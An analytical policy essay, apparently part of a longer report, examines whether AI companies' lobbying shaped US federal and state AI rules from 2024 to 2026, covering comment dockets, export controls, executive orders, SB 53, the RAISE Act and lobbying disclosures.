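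The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups in how much they cited their own work, although earlier research on the food industry had led them to expect businesses to do so more. Thirty-eight organisations made 55% of all the self-citations: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64% were preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. An agency worried about one-sided evidence should probably identify the heaviest self-citers rather than distrust a whole sector.

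The study can't measure influence because it counts the evidence commenters supplied, not the rules agencies changed. Tran and colleagues call the 40 dockets "potential regulations" but don't report how many proposed binding rules, and they acknowledge that many have not led to any regulation. One of their statistical models covers all 2,664 comments but only 26 dockets, and they don't explain why. They kept only dockets that led to a response, so they would tend to miss proposals that agencies abandoned, including any that lobbying blocked.

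Agencies reveal little about how they use comments on AI. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compared consultations in three countries, found that the US government gave few details about who had responded and did not show how comments had influenced a Commerce Department report on open models (those anyone can download).

### The AI Action Plan

In his first week back in office, President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan. The White House science office asked the public for ideas on 6 February 2025 and received 10,068 submissions by the deadline of 15 March. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank IFP, found that individuals sent about 93% of them. Most of these were very short, and around 95% concerned copyright, often its effect on artists.

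IFP also found 4,784 recommendations in 721 submissions from organisations. Frontier developers focused on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided the topics of ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Organisations as a whole made 605 recommendations about evidence of risks, including some for the government to require testing by developers or outside auditors.

Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out at the time that the companies did not all want the same things. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, found that frontier labs and internet platforms mostly wanted speed, while older suppliers of business technology more often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI. Hardly any companies pressed for safety, though Anthropic did.

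The White House published the plan in July 2025. It has no legal force, but it shows agencies what the president wants. Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem* compared the plan with comments from seven large companies, and IAPP compared it with comments from 755 organisations. The table combines their findings.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | Amazon, Google and OpenAI | Told agencies to consider limiting funds to states with burdensome AI rules |
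| Exempt data centres from some environmental reviews | OpenAI | Agreed |
| Create a nationwide water permit for data centres | Meta | Agreed |
| Support open models | Meta | Agreed |
| Build up federal testing of models for national security | Amazon and Anthropic | Agreed |
| Loosen controls on chip exports | Google and OpenAI | Called for stronger enforcement |
| Address copyright | Many organisations and nearly all individuals | Nothing |
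| Pass a federal privacy law | Many organisations | Nothing |
| Put guardrails on high-risk uses | Many organisations | Almost nothing |

Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* concluded that the administration seemed ready to give the big AI companies nearly everything they had asked for, apart from copyright exemptions. The plan was certainly responsive to them. Dinesh goes further and attributes the overlap between the plan and the companies' requests to their influence, arguing that the APA requires agencies to consider comments. But that duty applies when an agency makes a rule, and the White House was free to ignore the responses to its request for information.

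The companies also knew what the administration wanted before they wrote. According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page for the submissions, the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". A company that wanted to be heard would emphasise the requests that fitted that aim, so some of the agreement may come from companies adapting to the government.

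The results also depend on whose requests a researcher counts. IAPP lists the pressure on states as one of the plan's new ideas because it was not a major theme in the 755 comments. Dinesh counts the same provision as a success for the companies that asked for it.

The water permit is the best evidence that a comment made a difference. Under the Clean Water Act, builders need permission to fill in streams and wetlands, and a nationwide permit approves a category of projects in advance. Meta asked for one that would cover data centres. A WIRED reporter told PBS that the technology companies' request stood out for being so specific. FedScoop reported that the plan recommended a permit that "does not require a Pre-Construction Notification" and covers sites the size of a modern AI data centre. The Army Corps of Engineers later announced a nationwide permit for data centres, according to *Army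 Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* by NRDC, an environmental group that opposes the permit.

That is a clear path from a company's request to a binding decision, though the decision concerns wetlands rather than the safety of AI models. The administration was loosening environmental permitting for many industries, so it might have reached the same idea without the company's request. Drafts of the plan from before March 2025 could show whether it did, but the White House has not published any.

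### Reports on large training runs

The Commerce Department came closest to a federal rule for frontier developers in September 2024, when it proposed that they report regularly on their largest models. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have applied to anyone who planned, within six months, to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and to owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

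Each company would have notified the department every quarter, then had 30 days to answer questions about its training plans, its protections against theft and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. For example, a company that had tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have had to report the results. The department would have kept the answers confidential. The rule did not require a model to pass any test, so it would have given the government information without setting a safety standard.

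The department made some of the important decisions before it published the proposal. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had covered clusters with network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, and the proposal raised this to 300. The order had also set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, which the department left for a separate survey. The department already knew something about the companies it was regulating, because it had sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024. The docket doesn't show whether those companies had asked for either change.

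The comments closed on 11 October 2024. Industry groups mostly objected to the details:

- U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual instead of quarterly reports.
- CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from a technology trade association, supported the aim and asked for reports once or twice a year.
- SIIA's *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55 Establishing Reporting Requirements* (2024), from a software trade association, called quarterly reports a significant burden and asked how the department would protect sensitive data.
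- Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, asked for adjustments for open models on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

On the other side, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) called for fuller reports on testing, a confidential channel for workers and a registry of large collections of chips. Chaudhry wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks.

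The burden looks small for companies of this size. The department estimated that at most 15 companies met the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 83 hours a quarter, or roughly two weeks of one person's time. The estimate may have been far too low, and the companies may also have cared more about what they would have to reveal than about the paperwork.

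President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, 101 days after the comments closed, and the department never issued a final rule. A study that compared the direction of comments with the outcome would record a complete win for business, although the trade associations had mostly asked for fewer reports. The change of president explains the result much better than the comments do. The Republican platform of July 2024, released two months before the proposed rule, had already promised to repeal the order.

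Industry could still have influenced that promise, or the decision not to revive the rule. The department had claimed the power to collect the information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplies for national defence, which remained in force after the order was revoked. Some critics thought the department was stretching the Act, and the department might have lost in court, but a new administration that wanted the reports could have tried to get them.

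### The chip export rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced worldwide limits on sales of advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 close allies could buy them almost freely. Most other countries could each buy computing power equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre companies. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained largely barred from buying them. The rule also restricted exports of the weights, or learned parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

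The department issued this as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers comments. Companies had to start complying with most of it by 15 May, which was also the deadline for public comments. There was no proposal to compare it with, but companies had heard enough about the drafts to attack them publicly before the announcement.

Nvidia, which sells most of the chips in question, said the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, and complained that officials had written it in secret. Google called the controls unduly restrictive in its comment on the AI Action Plan, and OpenAI asked the government to move more countries into the top group, as Dinesh reports. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it to be stricter. It buys chips rather than selling them and competes with Chinese developers, so it had a commercial reason to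 want tight controls as well as a security argument for them.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Officials said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries in the second group. They decided before the comment period ended, so the public docket can hardly have been decisive.

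The change of president again seems the most important cause, since the new administration was not committed to a rule that its predecessor had issued in its last week. But it took almost four months to act on the rule, whereas it had revoked the executive order on its first day. The delay gave companies more time to make their case, and it gives us more reason to think that someone had to be persuaded.

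Foreign policy may also explain the decision. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, and his administration was negotiating large chip sales to the Gulf states, which the rule would have limited. Those sales also benefited Nvidia, so the company and the president wanted the same thing for partly different reasons. Nvidia did not get everything it wanted that spring. In April the administration had barred it from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion, but officials relented in the summer.

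The rescission also undermines Dinesh's main example of the limits of industry influence. Dinesh treats the AI Action Plan's section on export enforcement as a defeat for Google and OpenAI because the plan did not loosen the chip rule as they had asked. But the department had already abandoned that rule two months before the plan came out in July, so looking at the plan alone misses that the companies had already won most of what they wanted.

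### California's rules on automated decisions

The president has no authority over the California Privacy Protection Agency, so its rules make it easier to separate the effects of lobbying from those of a change of administration. The agency enforces a privacy law, strengthened by voters in 2020, that requires it to write rules on people's rights to opt out of automated decisions and to find out how companies make them. The rules cover the use of software in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters rather than the dangers of frontier models, but some provisions deleted from the drafts would have affected AI developers.

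The agency began the formal rulemaking in November 2024. Its proposal covered any technology that processed personal information and replaced human decisions or "substantially facilitated" them, for instance by producing a score that a person used as a key factor. It would also have let people opt out of some workplace monitoring and targeted advertising, and of the use of their personal information to train certain AI systems.

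Business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, said the rules would be too expensive and that the agency, whose job was privacy, was regulating AI in general. Some state legislators agreed, as did Governor Gavin Newsom, who warned about the costs in an April 2025 letter. Consumer groups and unions wanted the agency to keep the broad version of the rules.

In May 2025 the agency's board narrowed the proposal. It limited the definition to technology that replaced or "substantially replaced" human decisions, removed the opt-outs for advertising and AI training, and dropped insurance from the list of important decisions. The board adopted the rules unanimously in July, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the parts on automated decisions.

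Changing "facilitated" to "replaced" excludes a lot of software. Suppose a landlord uses a program that scores applicants from 1 to 100. Under the first version, the landlord would have had to let applicants opt out if the score was a key factor in the decision. Under the final version, the landlord avoids this duty if an employee understands the score, considers other relevant information and has the authority to overrule it. The agency's staff estimated that, under the revisions as a whole, 90% of the businesses originally covered by this part of the rules would no longer have to comply with it, and first-year costs would fall from $834 million to $143 million.

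This rule gives the best evidence of the three that industry lobbying influenced the text. Businesses asked for narrower definitions and the agency adopted them, and the same governor held office throughout. But the change has other plausible causes. The agency's executive director and the board member who had led the drafting, both widely seen as sympathetic to consumers, had left by the time of the revision. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had paid for the campaign behind the 2020 privacy law and was not an obvious ally of the companies, had opposed the broad version from the start.

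Newsom's letter may have mattered less than its timing suggests. The board had already asked its staff for narrower wording at a meeting on 4 April, almost three weeks before he wrote. But the governor appoints two of the board's five members, and the board would have known about the opposition in Sacramento well before the letter. Business groups could have influenced the rules mainly by persuading elected politicians, in which case the comments in the docket would only show what those groups wanted.

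Whether the agency was captured depends on what the public lost. Under the narrower rules, many people can't refuse a score that may decide whether they get an apartment. That looks like corrosive capture if the voters who passed the law meant to protect these people. But if the agency had no authority over so much ordinary software, or if the broad rules would have cost more than they were worth, business lobbying may have corrected a mistake.

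## What lobbying records, interviews and press accounts show about AI policy

Business groups in California may have done much of their lobbying in the governor's office and the legislature, where it would not appear in a docket. Researchers studying that kind of lobbying in federal AI policy have to rely on interviews, news reports and lobbyists' filings.

### What policy experts expect

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about what capture would look like in the United States and how companies would bring it about. The experts worried mainly that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that pursued some goals at the expense of others. The table lists the channels they mentioned most often.

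| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying officials and legislators directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or otherwise steering research | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to people they admire | 7 |
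| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

These numbers count how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. An expert might mention academic capture after watching it happen, or because it sounds plausible. With only 17 interviews, the counts for academic capture and information management differ by one person.

The interviews are more useful as a guide to where to look. Of these six channels, only advocacy would normally appear on a lobbying form, but agenda-setting can sometimes be traced through published proposals. In April, Thomas (2026) proposed a supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI, modelled on FINRA. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal AI governance in June, and Google's used the FINRA structure. Hassabis proposed his own version in July, and by late August a draft executive order for such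 a body was circulating in the administration.

An outsider's idea reached the White House in about four months, and Google took it up during that time. We can't tell from the dates whether the idea would have got there without Google's support. The Treasury, which backed it, regularly deals with financial regulators and could easily have thought of FINRA on its own.

### Coding the news

Birhane and co-authors (2026) derived 27 mechanisms of capture and applied them to 100 news articles. This kind of study identifies cases where reporters have described a tactic, which other researchers can follow up. It can't measure how common each tactic is, because reporters find out about some much more easily than others.

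If companies made 200 private calls to officials and sent 50 open letters in a year (the figures are invented), reporters might learn of 5% of the calls and 80% of the letters. With one article on each, they would publish 10 articles on calls and 40 on letters. Anyone who counted the articles would conclude that letters were four times as common as calls, when calls were in fact four times as common as letters.

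Several articles can also report the same event. In August 2026, President Trump and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed a proposed AI regulator by phone. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) credits the story to Politico, while *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) credits Business Insider. Politico and Business Insider have the same owner and seem to have shared the reporting. A careless coder could count the two articles and their two sources as four separate pieces of evidence.

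We can still learn more about one decision from a single well-sourced article than from all the lobbying forms combined. The article's value depends on who the reporter's sources were and what they stood to gain from talking.

### Lobbying disclosures

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies and lobbying firms report every quarter how much they spent or earned, which issues they worked on, and which agencies and houses of Congress they contacted.

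Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, and met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. The company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

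Larger technology companies still spend more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives first-quarter totals of $7.1 million for Meta, $4.4 million for Amazon, $2.9 million for Google, $1.6 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI. In 2025 Meta spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia spent $4.9 million that year, seven times as much as in 2024.

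Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* found that more than 3,500 people lobbied on AI at least once that year. Only 30% of them worked for software and services companies. The rest worked for hospitals, banks, broadcasters, defence contractors and others, so most of these lobbyists probably had little interest in how frontier models are tested.

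The forms leave out most of what a study of influence would need:

- Companies don't divide the money by issue. Meta's total also covers privacy, child safety and competition law.
- They don't have to say what they asked for. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports and Nvidia wants looser ones, but a form that lists "export controls" would look the same for both.
- They name the agency or house of Congress but not the official, and they give no dates for meetings. Nobody could use these forms to repeat Libgober's study of the Fed, which depended on knowing who had met the staff before each proposal.
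- An employee who spends less than 20% of their working time on lobbying doesn't count as a lobbyist. A chief executive can therefore call the president without anyone listing the call.

Spending is also a poor measure of effort when a company is this rich. Meta's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $60.8 billion, or about $28 million an hour, so it took in more than its 2025 lobbying budget every hour. Meta could afford to lobby ten times as hard. Access to the people who decide is scarcer than money, and the best-documented attempts to block federal AI policy in 2026 involved phone calls that cost nothing.

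### The executive order that Trump did not sign in May

On 21 May 2026 President Trump cancelled an executive order on AI on the day he was due to sign it. The order would have created some oversight of powerful new models without requiring licences. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had persuaded the White House to call it off. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been Trump's AI adviser. Musk and Meta denied swaying the decision, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*.

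Officials had already made a large concession by rewriting the draft to forbid mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press describes, but Sacks told a senior official that the voluntary reviews might become mandatory later. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the government's plan to vet models, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), so the industry was lobbying on both sides.

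Trump signed a different version 12 days later, which cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Axios (2026) published the leaked May text, so outsiders could compare an early draft with the signed order. They can rarely do this with executive orders, which need no proposal or comment period.

The opponents got a delay, and the final order was weaker than at least one earlier version. Sacks probably had some influence, since several outlets independently described his objections and the cancellation came so late. The evidence that Musk and Zuckerberg had influence is weaker because it rests on unnamed sources, whom spokesmen for both sides contradict. People inside the White House who had lost an argument might also prefer to blame billionaires.

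### The regulator that stalled in August

The administration's next plan, a draft executive order that later stalled, was more ambitious. It called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with the most advanced models, according to two people who had seen the draft and spoke to The Information for *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
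|---|---|
| Mid-August | White House officials describe the plan to Trump and to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| Week of 17 August | Trump and Zuckerberg discuss it by phone |
| 21 August | Sacks promotes a voluntary alternative on a podcast |
| By 28 August | Reporters learn that the draft has stalled |
| 4 September | Reports say the White House is still considering the plan |
| Second week of September | Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia reportedly each speak to Trump against it |
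| 24 September | Reporters learn that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body of their own |

Zhang Yaqi's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, is the fullest account of the August call and gives two versions from unnamed people. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg had opposed the regulator. Another person said Trump had placed the call, and that Zuckerberg hadn't asked him to change course but had urged him to appoint people who shared his own views on AI. Most observers regard those views as favouring light regulation.

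The second version may describe the more effective tactic, though it sounds milder. A company that gets sympathetic people appointed could benefit for years, whereas one that blocks a proposed regulator has to fight the next proposal too. Gormley found that former broadcasters on the communications commission tended to side with broadcasters, which suggests why influencing appointments might work.

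Huang's role is harder to establish. Li Jia, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, relaying The Information's reporting, attributes the stall to public objections from Huang and Zuckerberg. Duprey (2026), in *Gang of 3*, says they and Musk persuaded Trump in separate conversations in the second week of September. But Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, had reported on 28 August that the draft was stalled. The September conversations could have ended the plan, but they can't have caused it to stall in August.

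Sacks may have mattered more than any chief executive. He compared the proposed regulator to a motor vehicle office where models would queue for approval, and suggested copying the film industry's voluntary ratings instead. The administration had also said repeatedly that it did not want to license AI. Constantin sees a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after companies contact the White House, and events have happened in that order. But they would have happened in the same order if the White House had disliked mandatory rules from the start, since companies would have contacted it either way.

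The objectors' influence is therefore plausible but unproven. Capture is even harder to show, because it isn't clear that the public lost anything. Zuckerberg wrote in August that even a month's delay in releasing models would seriously endanger America's lead over China. The three executives in Duprey's account argued that the new body would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Fortune, critics see conflicts of interest in any such body. If an industry-funded regulator would have been a product of capture, Meta and Nvidia may have prevented capture for selfish reasons.

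Meta helped design the voluntary accord that came next. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a White House state dinner, about a week before the companies signed it.

### One senator's objection

On 29 September, the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to get a bill on AI safety reviews through the Senate by unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass quickly if nobody objects, but one Republican objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that two of Warner's other bills passed the Senate, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency.

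Unanimous consent is a very weak test of a bill's support. If each of 100 senators independently had a 1% chance of objecting (an invented figure), there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did. A company that wanted to stop a bill this way would need to persuade only one senator, and on its lobbying form it would report only that it had contacted the Senate. Despite the objection, Warner can still try the ordinary route, which takes far more time and usually needs 60 votes to end debate.

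There is no good evidence that a company asked for this objection. On the morning of the same day, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that wider negotiations were stuck and that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the election. So Warner's bill was short of support before anyone objected. The accord also gave senators who already had doubts a respectable reason to wait.

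Republicans' bills have run into the same obstacle. In mid-September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent for the AI Emergency Button Act and failed (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Sponsors sometimes make such requests expecting to lose, to force an opponent to object in public.

If a company did arrange the objection, it would resemble the car dealers' victory over the consumer bureau.

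### A revenue threshold in two state laws

State legislatures publish each version of a bill, so anyone can trace an exemption from draft to draft. In California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both now law, legislators changed the test for which AI developers must meet the strictest requirements.

An early version of SB 53, from February 2025, protected whistleblowers at companies that had trained a model using at least $100 million worth of computing. In July its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added safety requirements for anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Under the early September version, these developers still had to publish some information about each new model and report serious incidents, but only those with annual revenue over $500 million had to write and publish a safety framework.

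New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, covering companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Technology investors and trade groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced the spending threshold with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

A hypothetical start-up with $300 million in revenue and $150 million in training spending would have had to comply with the whole New York bill as it stood in June, but would escape the main requirements after the December deal. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold nothing would also escape them.

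The revenue threshold can be justified on the grounds that small companies have less money for compliance staff. It makes more sense as protection for start-ups than as a way to identify dangerous models, because a model's abilities depend much more on the computing that went into it than on what its developer earned last year. Opponents of both bills had warned about harm to start-ups, so the change at least responded to their concern. The drafts don't show who proposed the number.

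The largest developers gained nothing from the threshold but benefited from other changes to the bills. The July version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the September version dropped that requirement. The RAISE Act originally prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

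Although New York made some concessions, it requires companies to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

### The dispute over motive

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that people were right to be somewhat afraid of advanced AI. Sacks, then still at the White House, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

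This accusation applies the theory of raising rivals' costs, with Anthropic as the bootlegger and people worried about AI as the Baptists. Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with revenue under $500 million from its main requirements.

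SB 53's threshold exempts small companies, which is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic backed the law to burden small rivals. If that had been its aim, it should have opposed the exemption or waited for a bill without one. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only after the threshold was in the text, so we don't know whether it would have endorsed the bill without it. The law also applies to OpenAI, Google and Meta, and a company that already publishes a safety framework can comply more cheaply than a large competitor that doesn't.

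Anthropic has since gained another reason to want clear rules. After the June export-control order on its models, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios. After that experience, a company might prefer a strict but predictable regulator even if it didn't care about safety or its rivals.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes almost the opposite accusation to Sacks's, that companies use safety evaluations and similar techniques to steer officials away from binding law and towards voluntary standards that the companies control. Both accusations could be true of different companies, or of one company at different times, but they imply different behaviour. A company following the strategy Sacks describes would support binding rules with high fixed costs, while one following the strategy Yew and Judge describe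 would offer its own tests as a substitute for binding rules.

Developers of open models have a more practical worry, which is that they may be unable to meet some standards. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall the copies of an open model after its release. A standard that required monitoring or a shutdown switch would therefore be easy for a closed developer to meet and could be impossible for an open one. Li reports fears that the labs' proposed standards body would make it harder for open-model developers to help write the standards, although the plan would at first leave most of them out of its evaluations.

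Such a rule would not necessarily be a product of capture, because not being able to recall a dangerous model is a real reason for caution. Advocates of open models also have commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run these models, and Hess reports that it objected when the White House considered banning Chinese open models.

Critics also argue that the groups campaigning for stricter rules are themselves a rich special interest. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) describes how Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, helped pay for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, another safety group, received cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions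 of dollars from a single donor.

These groups can afford the lawyers and engineers that, as Carpenter and co-authors found, help commenters succeed, and they may well have influenced policy. Whether they could *capture* it depends partly on the definition. Carpenter and Moss reserve the word for a regulated industry, and a foundation that doesn't build AI doesn't profit from a safety rule. But if a donor owns shares in a company that a rule would help, a researcher who classifies the donor's grantees as "civil society" would repeat the mistake that Bertrand and co-authors warned about with corporate charities.

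Motive is only one part of the test for capture. Even if Anthropic's critics proved everything Sacks alleged about the company's motives, they would still have to show that the rules it supported left the public worse off.

### Companies against each other, and against voters

AI companies have disagreed too much in 2026 for their lobbying to be a single campaign. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the May order that Sacks opposed. Google DeepMind's chief executive proposed the kind of regulator that Meta's chief executive spoke against. Anthropic backed the limits on chip exports that Nvidia fought.

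OpenAI supported the cancelled order, but its president, Greg Brockman, has been among the main donors to Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules and raised about $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour safety rules.

Laffont and Tirole's model gives a reason to think such divisions help the public, because a rival can tell officials what a company would like to hide. But the companies can still share an interest in a weak rule. All the large developers benefited when New York cut its penalties, whatever they thought of the rest of the bill.

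Large AI companies have also lost when they mostly agreed. They generally prefer one federal standard to 50 state laws, and in 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Legislators took the ban out of a tax and spending bill at the last minute, as Bloomberg Government recounts. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. State officials, child-safety groups and some conservatives had campaigned against the ban, which fits Olson's theory that industry does worse against organised opponents.

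The industry's campaign groups also did poorly in the November 2026 elections, while groups that favoured safety rules did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). These results are evidence against the idea that AI companies can simply buy the legislators they want. They are weaker evidence of how voters feel about AI, since Transformer judged that the issue decided few votes outside some local races. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so a group's record depended heavily on which candidates it had happened to support.

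Election results also don't measure how campaign spending affects legislators it didn't target. A member of Congress who sees an industry group spend millions against a colleague may decide to avoid AI legislation and never introduce a bill they otherwise would have.

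## Which findings carry over to frontier AI

If Congress gives an agency power over frontier AI, lobbyists will turn to that agency. Nearly all the systematic evidence on what would happen next comes from other industries. A finding about factories or banks is worth applying to AI only if the condition that produced it also holds there.

### The case against borrowing

Almost all of the studies cover established agencies carrying out detailed statutes, and frontier AI has neither. When the EPA wrote its limits on toxic air pollution, Congress had already listed the pollutants and set deadlines, so companies could argue about how strict a limit should be but had little hope of avoiding one. AI companies can still hope to stop a law from passing, so their lobbyists have little reason to spend months on the definition of a training run. Research on how companies bargain over the details of rules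 may therefore be a poor guide to current AI lobbying.

That objection is right about the present, but it is weaker as a forecast of what would follow a new law, because some of the best evidence concerns agencies doing something for the first time. The Fed had never capped debit card fees before the Dodd-Frank Act, five agencies had to define market making from scratch for the Volcker Rule, and the FDA had never regulated most e-cigarettes. Lobbyists were active in all three cases. But these were established agencies taking on new tasks. The Fed had supervised banks for almost a century and had staff who could survey their costs, while CAISI has a tiny budget and keeps losing its directors.

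The grades below therefore assume that Congress gives the Commerce Department, or a commission like the SEC, power to write binding rules for frontier developers. A finding transfers strongly if the condition behind it would then hold for AI, partially if only part of it would, and weakly if most of it would not. A strong grade does not mean the original evidence was good. All seven findings concern access, responsiveness or influence, so none can show that an AI regulator would be captured.

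### Seven findings and what produced them

Yackee and Yackee found that business comments influence rules, but they studied rules that drew only about fifty comments each. Companies probably knew things about those rules' subjects that the agency didn't. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers far more comments, 42.3 million sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. The researchers used language models to match claims in the comments to provisions in the rules. When a claim matched a provision the agency had altered, the final text adopted the commenter's wording 11% of the time and paraphrased the claim another 12% of the time. For provisions the agency had added, the figures were 26% and 32%.

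These percentages leave out every provision that an agency kept as it was or deleted, so they overstate how often commenters get their way. The agency might also have chosen the same words without the comments. Even so, the percentages make it hard to argue that comments are a formality. A rule on frontier AI would meet only part of Yackee and Yackee's condition, because the agency would need facts from developers but the rule would not be obscure.

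The finding that industry dominates early private contact with regulators should carry over most easily. The EPA depended on factories for emissions data, and AI developers likewise hold the training records, the unreleased models and most of the test results. AI safety groups are richer and better connected than most of the groups that faced the boat manufacturers, so industry seems unlikely to have 120 contacts for every one of theirs. The Volcker Rule also suggests that unequal access doesn't necessarily determine what the final rule requires.

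Yackee's evidence that private lobbying blocks rules came from transport agencies, which could drop a plan without many people outside the field noticing. An AI regulator would often be just as free not to act, unless Congress ordered it to write particular rules. But more people would notice if it dropped a plan. Reporters learned of the phone calls against the 2026 executive orders within days or weeks. A regulator could still quietly leave one test out of a draft. Yackee's survey also didn't show that businesses did most of the blocking, so even if its findings applied fully to AI, they wouldn't show that AI companies would do most of it.

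The White House can remove a provision during review only if an agency sends it a draft that officials can change before the public sees it. A Commerce Department rule on frontier AI would almost certainly go through OIRA's cost-benefit review, and companies write about costs more than anything else. Spangher and colleagues found that 63% of industry's claims were mainly about economics, while labour unions' claims were most often about safety (39%).

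This kind of review is hard to apply to a rule meant to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a testing rule costs $200 million a year and might prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion (the figures are invented). The rule pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.02 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so reviewers can assume whatever effect supports their view of the rule. The finding carries over strongly to frontier AI, except for emergency orders and individual licences, which would not go through OIRA's review of rules.

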